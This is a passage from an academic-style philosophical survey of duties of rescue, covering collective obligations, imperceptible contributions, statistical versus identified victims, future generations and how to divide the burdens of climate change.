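Aas closes this loophole by arguing that a member of a group with a duty to act must at least be *ready* to do her part if enough others will do theirs. He imagines that only the Roman emperor Caligula's bodyguards can get rid of him, that no guard can kill him alone, and that surveillance prevents them from plotting. A guard who would join an attempt that looked likely to succeed has done all we can ask of him, while one who would hang back even then has not, although the two look the same from the outside.

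All four strangers on the beach fail this test, because none of them would row even with a willing crew. If one of them would have rowed, only the other three are at fault. This explanation seems better than the others, because it lets us blame every idler without requiring anyone to drag at a boat she can't move. Fault then depends on what someone *would* have done, which may be hard to prove. But we judge people this way in other cases too, as when we think badly of a man who would have let a child drown if her mother had not been watching.

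People who are all ready to help may still save no one if each silently waits for the others to stand up. Aas replies that being ready includes being willing to do whatever is needed to get everyone to act, such as signalling to the others. So Collins's shout is still required when it might work, but as part of being ready to row rather than as a separate duty.

Aas thinks a group has a duty if its members must be ready and their readiness would probably lead to success. Three kinds of fact could therefore defeat a claim that the group must act:

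- **The sacrifice is too great.** If sharks surround the swimmer, perhaps nobody has to be ready to go.
- **The members are unable to do their parts.** If too few of them can row, there is nothing for them to be ready to do.
- **Readiness would not be enough.** If they share no language and can't coordinate the rescue without one, they might all be ready and still fail.

Aas goes further and argues that an unstructured group can itself be an agent. If the four had struggled with the boat but reached the swimmer too late, we would say that *they tried to save her*. None of them tried to save her alone, so Aas concludes that the group itself tried. This is weak evidence for a separate agent, because two friends can own a house that neither owns alone without there being a third owner.

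Björnsson attributes the failure to how little people care. In one version of his lifeboat story, each adult saves only her own child because the other children are not of her race. No adult could have saved all the children alone, but the adults could easily have done so together. Björnsson thinks they are jointly blameworthy for failing to do so out of disregard for the other children's lives. In *Group Duties Without Decision-Making Procedures*, he argues that we should understand such duties as shared, rather than as the set of separate duties to coordinate that Collins proposes. This dispute changes very little for the people on the beach, since all these philosophers would tell them to get up and see whether the others will row.

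### What should we do?

There is one kind of case in which it matters more whether people think as individuals or as a group. Blomberg and Petersson, in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, describe two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, who approach a burning building from opposite sides. One child is trapped in the first room and two children are trapped in the second. A rescue works only if both neighbours go to the same room. They can't talk, and each knows everything the other knows. The number of children saved depends on both choices:

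| | Benny goes to the first room | Benny goes to the second room |
|---|---|---|
| **Agnetha goes to the first room** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agnetha goes to the second room** | 0 | 2 |

They should both go to the second room. But if Agnetha asks only what *she* should do, she gets no definite answer, because she should go to whichever room Benny does, and he should go to whichever room she does. Standard game theory, which treats each player as choosing the best response to the other, does not determine which room they should pick.

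Agnetha might assume that Benny is equally likely to choose either room. Choosing the second room would then save 0.5 × 2 = 1 child on average, and choosing the first only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Blomberg and Petersson object that she knows Benny can do the same calculation. If it gives him a reason to choose the second room, she can no longer assume that he is equally likely to choose either, as her calculation requires.

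The problem disappears if both ask what *we* should do. The best thing for them to do together is to save two children, and each can then work out their own part. Psychologists and economists call this team reasoning. Blomberg and Petersson argue that several people can have a collective duty only if each is able to see the situation from the group's point of view and think about what the group ought to do, though they need not actually do so. The four strangers can therefore have a collective duty even if they never think of themselves as a crew.

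On this account, a collective duty can exist without any individual duty to contribute. One suggestion in an online discussion of *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation* is that if one neighbour refuses to help because he doesn't want his clothes to smell of smoke, the other no longer has a duty to go in, but the two still have a duty together. That fits the table of rowers well, but it doesn't explain what the unwilling neighbour himself did wrong. Aas's requirement that he be ready provides that explanation.

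In an earlier version of the paper, Blomberg and Petersson (2020) noted that Held's passengers would find it easy to think as a group, because they share a small space and can talk to one another. Blomberg and Petersson doubt that what holds for two neighbours also holds for the citizens of a dictatorship or the affluent people of the world, who are in a very different position.

### Poverty as a society's duty

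Schroeder applies the idea to large groups. He suggests that the duty to help the needy belongs first to societies, and that this is why individuals seem to have some choice about how much to give.

He starts with a piano trio who rehearse in David's house and agree to paint it in return. One of the players, Alice, falls ill, and David comes home to a house that is two-thirds painted. The other two can't just tell David to take his complaint to Alice, because the trio as a whole owes him a painted house, however its members divide the work.

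A group with a duty therefore needs a plan, and a back-up plan in case some members don't do their part. Schroeder applies this to Megan and Nick, who come across two drowning children. Megan saves one, and Nick walks on. With so little time and nobody else there, the only reasonable back-up plan is for Megan to save the other child too, so she must. Under Murphy's limit, she could stop once she had done her fair share.

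Famine relief is different because it has many reasonable back-up plans. If donations fall short, a society could raise taxes, offer rewards for giving, or ask those who already give to give more. Schroeder argues that until the society chooses one, there is no fact about exactly how much more Megan owes.

We can't always work out a group's plan by adding up its members' opinions. Suppose the three directors of a company agree that it must cut costs to survive, but one wants to lay off workers, another to reduce benefits and another to defer pay. Each proposal loses by two votes to one. The directors have to do something more to settle on a plan, such as debate the options and vote again. Schroeder thinks that a society faces the same task, and that its members must help it to get organised by voting, lobbying or protesting. Until it succeeds, even members who have done what was required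 of them are party to a moral failure.

His account explains why Megan must save the second child but need not give away most of her income. However, it seems to reward indecision. If our beach had three boats and the four strangers never agreed which to take, his account seems to imply that nobody would have to row yet, which the swimmer would hardly accept. The problem is limited if, as Schroeder suspects, *any* reasonable plan would require most people in rich countries to give far more than they do, because uncertainty about the exact amount would then not excuse giving almost nothing.

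He also admits a more serious limitation. If people's need alone creates a duty to help them, individuals have that duty as well as groups, so a society's duty would take nothing away from Megan's. His proposal works best if the duty comes from something the society has done or agreed to, such as imposing unfair treaties, as Pogge believes. Singer thinks need is enough to create the duty.

### Drops of water

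Each rower in the boat makes an obvious difference, since two rowers can't reach the swimmer and three can. But when thousands or millions of people contribute, one contribution may seem to make no difference. Schwenkenbecher, in *Massively shared obligations*, discusses such cases, where the people who could help are also scattered across the globe.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the desert, 10,000 wounded men lie suffering from terrible thirst. Another 10,000 people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will take it to the men and share it out equally. Each pint gives each man about one extra drop, too little for anyone to feel the difference. A person might therefore keep her pint, reasoning that it would relieve no one's thirst. But if all 10,000 people reason this way, the men get nothing.

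Parfit thought it was a mistake to ignore effects just because they are tiny or imperceptible. He also argued that someone can be required to do an act that benefits nobody because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people, and that an act that harms nobody can be wrong because it belongs to a set that together cause harm.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, an American philosopher, resisted this conclusion about harm in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). His example is someone who goes for a Sunday drive, just for fun, in a car that burns a lot of petrol. Climate change will happen whether or not she goes, and Sinnott-Armstrong argued that her drive harms nobody. He still thought that governments have a duty to act on climate change and that citizens should press them to do so. *Don't Join the Joyride* (2019) argues that such drives are still wrong, though it accepts that one person is very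 unlikely to make a significant difference.

Judging a single drive can hide the harm done by all the drives a person takes. Hindriks notes in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands* that an affluent person causes substantial harm over a lifetime. Kahn extends Collins's approach to people whose uncoordinated acts add up to a harm. On this view, they must organise to prevent the harm they would otherwise keep helping to create.

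### One chance in five hundred

Shelly Kagan offered a consequentialist answer in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). He imagined a butcher who orders chickens in batches of 25. Only one purchase in 25 triggers the next order, so each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer and die. On average, that is one chicken per customer, the same as if the butcher had ordered each bird separately.

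The same reasoning applies to gifts. Suppose a lifeboat charity launches one boat for every 500 gifts it receives, and each boat saves one life. The first 499 gifts launch nothing, and the 500th launches a boat. A donor who doesn't know where her gift falls has a 1 in 500 chance of saving a life, so the expected value of her gift is

(499/500 × 0) + (1/500 × 1) = 1/500 of a life.

If each gift is $10, saving a life costs $5,000, which is within GiveWell's range for its top charities. Someone who gives $10 a month for 40 years makes 480 gifts. On average she saves just under one life, and if each gift's chance of saving a life is independent of the others, she has about a 62 per cent chance of saving at least one. She will probably never find out whether she did, but that is no reason to give less.

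This calculation assumes that her gift is as likely as any other to be the one that completes a batch. The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that this is often false in real markets, because producers and shops keep spare stock and throw some of it away, so a small change in sales may not affect how much anyone produces. Kagan's calculation uses the *average* effect of a purchase instead of the effect of one additional purchase, which is the relevant figure.

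To illustrate the objection with the lifeboats, suppose the charity counts its gifts once a year and always gets between 10,150 and 10,350. It always launches 20 boats, because 20 boats need 10,000 gifts and a 21st would need 10,500. In a year with 10,250 gifts, it saves one life for every 512 gifts on average, but one more gift has almost no chance of launching another boat.

Budolfson's objection is strong if the charity wastes the extra money. If the charity saves it for next year, every gift brings another boat closer, and Kagan's figure is about right again. A shop can't save meat it has thrown away, so the objection counts more against Kagan's argument about buying a chicken than against the same argument about giving to a well-run charity. The argument applies even more easily to mosquito nets, since a gift of $600 pays for roughly a hundred.

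### Helping without making a difference

Kagan's reply works only if some contributions make a difference. He argued that some must, even in cases like Parfit's, because if a man suffers terribly with no water and feels fine after a pint, then at some point an extra drop must make him feel better. The philosopher Julia Nefsky disagrees, because "less thirsty" may be vague in the way that "bald" is. A man can go bald by losing one hair at a time, although no single loss makes him bald.

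In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argues that we need not find the crucial drop, because someone can help bring about a result without making the difference to whether it happens. On her account, someone can help if the result might still fail to come about at least partly because too few people contribute. A pint can help when the water cart is half empty, even if no man will feel its effect, but not once the men are certain to get all the water they need.

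For a simpler example, suppose ten people drag the boat down the beach to the water when eight would have been enough. If any one of them had let go, the boat would still have moved, so no single person's help was necessary. But it would be strange to tell all ten that they had not helped, because the boat might have stuck if too many of them had stopped pulling.

Nefsky's distinction explains how a contribution can have a point, but not how much someone must sacrifice to make it. Suppose one of the people in the desert could give her pint to a thirsty man beside her, who would certainly feel the benefit. If the cart will be almost full without her pint, it is hard to believe that she should add it to the cart instead.

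Hindriks proposes that a person has a duty to contribute only if the prospect of success is good enough and she can raise its probability to an appropriate extent. If the cart is half empty, her pint might well meet this condition. If nobody else will contribute, or if others have already done nearly everything necessary, it probably will not. The condition is sensible for campaigns and other efforts that succeed only if enough people join in. It is less helpful with Parfit's imperceptible drops, because there may be no amount of water that counts as success, in which case one more pint cannot make success more likely.

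## Is there a duty to prevent harm that has not yet begun?

The swimmer half a mile out and the thirsty men in the desert already need help. People can also act earlier, for instance by fencing a pond before any child falls in. The fence protects children who are safe for now, most of whom would never have come to harm without it. Other dangers are so far in the future that they threaten people who have not been born.

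### A rescue or a fence

Suppose 1,000 children live near a pond, and each has a 0.3 per cent chance of drowning in it this year. A fence would cut that chance to 0.1 per cent. On average, three children would drown without the fence and one with it, so the fence would prevent two deaths. Yet it would raise each child's chance of surviving the year by only 0.2 percentage points, and would almost certainly make no difference to any given child.

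The children the fence would save are statistical victims, because nobody can say in advance who they are. The American economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money for an operation to keep one little girl alive until Christmas, but hardly notice a cut in hospital budgets that will cause a few extra deaths.

Now suppose a child is trapped in a flooded drain, and the town can afford either the fence or divers to rescue her. The fence would save two lives on average and the divers would save one, but most people would find it very hard to leave her there. In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen named this reaction the *rule of rescue* in medicine. Doctors and the public feel bound to try to save an identifiable person who is about to die, even when the money would save more lives elsewhere.

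In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for most transplants for poor patients so that it could offer basic care to about 1,500 other people. About thirty of the poor patients would have needed a transplant. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died that December while his family was still raising money for one. His death was national news, but nobody could have reported on a child who lived because of the basic care, since nobody knew which children those were.

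Singer's principle does not support the rule of rescue, since two deaths are worse than one. Miller, who bases the right to be rescued on an encounter between two people, can say that the child in the drain has a claim that the children playing near the pond do not yet have. The rule also has a practical justification, because money saved by refusing a rescue is often spent on something other than a fence. But if the town would build the fence, defenders of the rule have to explain why the two children who will otherwise drown should count for less than the child in the drain.

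### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

The choice is especially awkward for Scanlon's contractualism, which compares the reasons of one person at a time and doesn't let small losses add up. On the *ex ante* view, which judges by a person's prospects, a child loses a 0.2-point improvement in her chance of survival if the town builds no fence. On the *ex post* view, which judges by how things turn out, a child who drowns because there was no fence loses her life.

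On the prospects view, the child in the drain has a claim 500 times as strong as anyone else's, because the divers would raise her chance of survival from zero to 100 per cent. The town must therefore send the divers, even if 100,000 children live near the pond and the fence would prevent 200 deaths, because the larger numbers don't strengthen any single child's claim. On the outcome view, each child who would drown without the fence has as strong a claim as the child in the drain, and there will probably be more than one such child.

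Johann Frick defended the prospects view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) with a case about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of the following:

- **The first vaccine** is certain to save every child, but leaves each with a limp for life.
- **The second vaccine** gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying because it does not work. About 1,000 children will die.
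- **The third vaccine** keeps 999,000 children in full health, but is certain to fail in 1,000 whom doctors can already pick out by their genes.

A parent thinking only of her own child could well prefer the second vaccine to the first, and Frick thinks we can justify it to every child on that ground. We can't justify the third that way, because 1,000 of the children have genes that prevent them from benefiting. On the outcome view, the second and third vaccines are equivalent, since about 1,000 children die either way, and it seems we must choose the first over either of them.

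The outcome view has a worse problem with everyday life. If a country allows delivery vans, one of them will sooner or later kill a pedestrian, and nobody's interest in getting parcels is as important as a life. The view therefore seems to require banning the vans. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) argues that many principles presented as contractualist actually add up interests across people. She thinks the rest would forbid all action if we applied them to ordinary activities that put others at some risk.

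But the prospects view makes people's claims depend heavily on what we happen to know. Suppose a sealed file lists the children who will drown without a fence. While it stays shut, each child near the pond has only her 0.2-point claim. Once a clerk opens it, the listed children have claims to be saved from death, although he has learned nothing new about how many will die. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen objects that prospects views make irrelevant information about identity matter in this way, and that they also permit objectionable rules. For example, a rule that picks a few people by lottery for lethal medical experiments could improve everyone's prospects if the experiments led to enough cures. Frick replies that each step must be justifiable when someone carries it out, and that by the time the doctor begins the experiment, the person chosen has a strong complaint.

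This reply deals with the lottery but not with the file. The philosopher Tomi Francis also finds it implausible to give identified people the priority that the prospects view gives them. He argues that we should sometimes spare a great many people a small risk of serious harm rather than spare a few people certain serious harm. He doesn't accept the outcome view either, because he thinks it fails to respect the fact that people live separate lives.

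Zameska, in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, defends priority for identified victims on different grounds. Contractualists want to justify their actions to actual people. The child in the drain is an actual person, but there may be no child who would drown without a fence. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of the 1,000 children would drown without one is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. This difference is real but small. With 100,000 children, the chance that nobody would drown practically disappears, so uncertainty about whether there will be a victim can't justify leaving 200 of them to die.

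Doctors and officials also have to choose between groups of statistical victims. Suppose the town could either build the fence or give swimming lessons to ten reckless children who each have a 10 per cent chance of drowning, and the lessons would remove that risk. The lessons would prevent one death on average and the fence two, but each reckless child would gain fifty times as much as a child protected by the fence. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out this conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, and John (2014) discusses it in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*. John finds that the prospects view matches our intuitions in many such cases, but doubts that it can match all of them.

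Some of those intuitions concern what happens after someone is harmed. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the prospects view can't explain why people injured by a useful but risky practice should receive compensation. The pedestrian may have had excellent prospects, but he was still injured. Suikkanen proposes to count both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. Something like this seems right. Frick himself accepts that morality includes more than what we can justify to each person, and that the number of deaths can give us a separate reason to build the fence.

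### Rokia and the millions

Perhaps we favour the child in the drain only because she moves us. In the best-known test of this idea, *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people at an American university $5 to complete a survey about technology, then gave them a letter from the charity Save the Children. Some read that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi, along with similar figures for other countries. Others saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali facing severe hunger. Half of each group had first read a short lesson that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Everyone could then donate any of their $5 by putting it in an envelope.

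| Letter | Average gift without the lesson | Average gift after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to Rokia. In another experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's letter cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. Small and colleagues concluded that thinking analytically weakens sympathy for a particular victim without creating any for the rest. However, people who read about Rokia in the first experiment did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, which fits this explanation poorly.

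Later researchers could not reproduce the basic effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated and extended the study in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and found no support for the effect. The first experiment's effect size was 0.06 on a standard measure where zero means no effect. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, gives the new figure as 0.000, with an upper limit of 0.003. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) ran a related experiment on 2,003 Americans in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* and found no evidence that people would contribute more to one identified victim than to one unidentified victim. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found that details about a particular child made people more emotional but not more willing to donate.

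The letter about Rokia was a poor test of the choice between rescuing someone now and preventing later harm. She differed from the millions in being a single, identifiable person, but all of them were already hungry. An earlier study that Small and colleagues describe comes closer. People gave more towards a house for a poor family if they read that the charity *had selected* the family than if they read that it *would select* one, though neither group learned anything about the family. That result needs its own replication. For now, philosophers can't safely assume that people have a strong general bias towards identified victims, either to explain away the rule of rescue or to support it.

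### Getting ready

A person can also prepare for a rescue by making sure she will be able to carry it out. A lifeguard who gets drunk before his shift may be unable to save a swimmer who later calls for help. We can blame him for getting drunk, though not for failing to carry out a rescue that had become impossible for him.

In 2018, the political theorist Chiara Cordelli defended a principle that explains this. As stated in *On Moral Obligations and Our Chances of Fulfilling Them* (Akhlaghi, 2020), the principle is that we have a moral reason not to do something that will foreseeably make it impossible to fulfil an obligation we already have. Other considerations can outweigh that reason. The lifeguard has such an obligation because he took the job. For a passer-by, the principle applies only if the duty of rescue already binds him before he meets anyone in danger. It is natural to think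 that it does, since we don't suppose that he acquires a whole new set of moral duties when he reaches the pond.

Duties to prepare could make the duty to rescue more demanding. The teacher who can spare £6,000 a year knows that more appeals will come. If she commits all of it to payments on a sports car, she will have nothing to give next year, but that will be a poor excuse because she chose to put herself in that position. The same reasoning can't apply to every commitment that reduces what she can give, or she would have to avoid having children.

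Akhlaghi extends the idea to acts that make a duty much less likely to be fulfilled, but not impossible. He thinks it is wrong, other things being equal, to do something if one has good reason to believe it will drastically lower one's chances of fulfilling a duty compared with an available alternative. Smoking and drug abuse are among his examples of acts that can do this. The principle gives a private person only a weak reason to learn to swim, because most people never come across anyone drowning. It gives a much stronger reason to a town with 1,000 children near a pond, where the chance of at least one drowning within the year is about 95 per cent.

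### People who do not exist yet

The children near the pond already exist. Victims who have yet to be born raise a more puzzling problem, because what we do now can affect who they will be. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A large change in how people live alters who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, everyone alive may be someone who would not otherwise have existed.

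In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a community that can either conserve its resources or use them up. If it uses them up, people will live slightly better for a couple of centuries and then much worse for a long time. Yet the people who live in those poorer centuries would never have existed if the community had conserved. As long as their lives are worth living, using up the resources has not made any of them worse off. The policy seems clearly wrong, but it is hard to identify anyone it has wronged. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*.

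A passer-by who wades in leaves the child better off than she would otherwise have been. A community that conserves its resources doesn't do this for the people who would have been poor, because its choice leads to other, better-off people living in their place. This difference undermines the comparison between conservation and rescue.

Singer's principle can largely accommodate this problem, because it requires us to prevent bad things whether or not anyone in particular benefits. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. The problem is harder for accounts on which the passer-by owes the rescue *to the child*. Rahul Kumar has argued that contractualists can owe something to whoever turns out to occupy a certain position, such as being someone's child, without knowing who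 that will be. This helps, but contractualists still have to explain what complaint that person has if she would otherwise never have lived.

The problem affects only some harm to future people. Parfit also imagined leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. If the glass had no effect on who was born, it harms her, and the delay makes no difference. He also described a community that buries nuclear waste where an earthquake will release it centuries later, killing thousands of people who owe their existence to the policy. They can certainly complain about an engineer of their own time who sees a crack opening, could easily seal it and goes home, though perhaps not about the community's choice of policy. Once people exist, others can rescue them or fail to, however they came to exist.

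### Harm from one's own past acts

The engineer had no part in burying the waste. Someone who had helped bury it would be more like the woman in Hanna's example, who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the man who will drink from it. Hanna points out that if the woman keeps quiet, she fails to stop what she did that morning from becoming a killing, rather than killing him by her silence. That may be why the man's claim on her seems stronger than that of the five drowning strangers she could save instead.

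Persson imagines a woman who feels a spasm starting in the finger she has on the trigger of a gun. If she doesn't suppress it, the gun will go off and kill Vic. Persson asks why it should matter morally that the cause of death is inside her body rather than outside it. Perhaps it doesn't matter much in the case of the spasm. The poisoner is different because she chose to put the man in danger, and she has no right to leave him to bear the consequences.

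According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charlotte Franziska Unruh argues that such cases belong to a larger class in which someone is relevant to a harm in more than one way, and that they arise often in decisions that affect future generations. Her example is whether to limit the climate change that will result from our own past emissions. Carbon dioxide that a country released decades ago is still warming the planet, and the country can still limit the harm, for instance by building sea walls or taking carbon out of the air. If it does nothing, it fails to prevent a harm that it helped cause.

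The comparison may be limited, because the poisoner meant to kill, while a country that burned coal in 1900 did not know the danger. Suppose instead that a cook has mixed up two jars and put rat poison in the sugar bowl. She must surely warn the man who is reaching for it, but it is less clear that she must save him rather than five people drowning outside. Her innocent mistake seems to give his claim to be saved some extra weight, though less than if she had tried to murder him.

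The comparison also helps with the non-identity problem. A century of industry has affected who is alive today, so it is hard to show that its emissions made any particular person worse off. But suppose that the poisoner's trip to buy the poison, many years ago, delayed a bus, and the victim's parents met on it because of the delay. She must still warn him not to drink the tea, even though he would not exist if she had not made that trip.

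### Does the doctrine forbid us to move?

If past acts can create such duties, it matters how much harm we do. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argued in 2021 that anyone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing faces an alarming answer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost anything we do has effects that spread. Driving to the shops holds up other drivers by a few seconds, which can change when they conceive a child and so which child they have. That child will affect thousands of others.
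2. Over the centuries, some people will therefore die in accidents that would not have happened if we had stayed at home. Others will escape accidents that would have killed them. We can't foresee any of this, and have no reason to expect more deaths than rescues.
3. If the doctrine is true, the deaths that our trip prevents don't make up for those it causes.
4. A trip to the shops is nowhere near important enough to justify causing deaths. We should therefore do as little as possible.

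A consequentialist can dismiss this because the unforeseeable good and bad effects cancel out, but a defender of the doctrine can't, or at least not so quickly. If she agrees with Parfit about the broken glass, she also can't simply say that the deaths are too remote to count.

Unruh replied in 2023 that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when our action, judged in advance, raises somebody's risk of harm. The drive to the shops will lead to deaths through its distant effects, but for any given person those effects are as likely to prevent an accident as to cause one. So nobody can object that they worsened her prospects.

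This is the most promising reply, and it lets the doctrine still apply where people want it to, since holding a child under water raises her risk a great deal. But it has trouble with a machine that pays you £10 each time you press a button, then kills one random person and saves another from death. Pressing the button leaves everyone's overall risk unchanged, yet doing so for £10 seems monstrous. Unruh's reply appears to treat it no more severely than letting one person die while another survives. She could answer that the machine disturbs us because we picture a definite victim, but defenders of the outcome view already make that point.

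The reply also doesn't excuse everything we do in a car. The random effects on traffic leave people's prospects unchanged, but the exhaust from burning petrol adds, however slightly, to dangers that scientists can predict.

### Dividing the burden of climate change

Schwenkenbecher compares five million citizens of rich countries who cut their emissions with five passers-by who together save a driver from a wreck. The citizens act on a duty not to harm, whereas the passers-by act on a duty to assist. The citizens act jointly if they belong to a campaign and count on one another, but if each cuts back without considering the others, the result is only the sum of their separate actions. But she denies that humanity as a whole has a joint duty to limit climate change, and says the same of poverty.

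States are better placed to act together, since there are fewer than 200 of them and their representatives meet every year to negotiate on climate. So it makes sense to say states have a collective duty here even if humanity does not.

Part of that duty comes from causing harm. A country that goes on emitting must cut its emissions for the same reason that a factory must stop poisoning a river, and its past emissions give it something like the cook's duty to warn. This is the *polluter pays* principle. It leaves gaps, because some emitters are dead, some could not have known better, and some are too poor to pay. Someone still has to protect the people in danger, and the argument for this is much closer to the argument for rescuing the child in the pond. Those who can help without too great a burden must do so, whoever caused the flood. Philosophers call this the *ability to pay* principle.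 The political theorist Simon Caney has defended a combination in which polluters pay for the harm they are responsible for and the wealthy cover the rest.

Suppose protection costs £100 billion, and half of the danger comes from emissions that nobody can fairly be charged for. With three imaginary countries, the bill would look like this:

| Country | Share of emissions | Share of spare wealth | Polluter pays | Ability to pay | Combination |
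|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old industrial power | 60% | 40% | £60bn | £40bn | £50bn |
| Recent industrial power | 30% | 20% | £30bn | £20bn | £25bn |
| Rich country with little industry | 10% | 40% | £10bn | £40bn | £25bn |

The argument matters most for the last country. If climate change were only a matter of harm, that country could pay its £10 billion and do nothing more while the water rose elsewhere. Anyone who thinks that the passer-by must wade in should find that hard to accept.

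Philosophers also disagree about what individuals should do about climate change. Sinnott-Armstrong leaves most of the work to governments. In *Climate Matters* (2012), John Broome argues that governments should aim to make the world better, while each person has a duty of justice not to harm others. He thinks each person should therefore cancel out her own emissions, for example by paying for projects that reduce emissions elsewhere. He estimated that a typical person in a rich country emits enough over a lifetime to destroy about six months of healthy human life. He accepts that her money could do more good fighting disease, but he thinks saving one person doesn't settle what she owes to another whom she has harmed. His argument relies on the doctrine of doing and allowing, which a consequentialist would reject, telling her to spend the money on mosquito nets because that would do more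 good.

Future generations can't negotiate, so each generation enjoys the benefits of its emissions and leaves most of the harm to the next. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has called this buck-passing. How much the present generation should do depends partly on whether a death matters less because it comes later. Nicholas Stern's review for the British government (2006) discounted future well-being by only 0.1 per cent a year, to allow for the chance that humanity will die out. The economist William Nordhaus used 1.5 per cent. At Stern's rate, a death in a hundred years counts for about nine-tenths of a death today, and at Nordhaus's for less than a quarter. Most philosophers who write about this side with Stern. It is hard to see why the date should matter if the child in the wood bleeds just as much in a hundred years.

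A better reason for letting later generations pay something is that they may be richer than we are. Broome suggests that the present generation could cut its emissions and make up its losses by investing less in other things, such as roads and factories. Future people would inherit fewer of those but a safer climate, and would still be better off overall. Broome thinks this would be unjust, because the victims would in effect be paying the polluters to stop, but he prefers it to letting the emissions continue.
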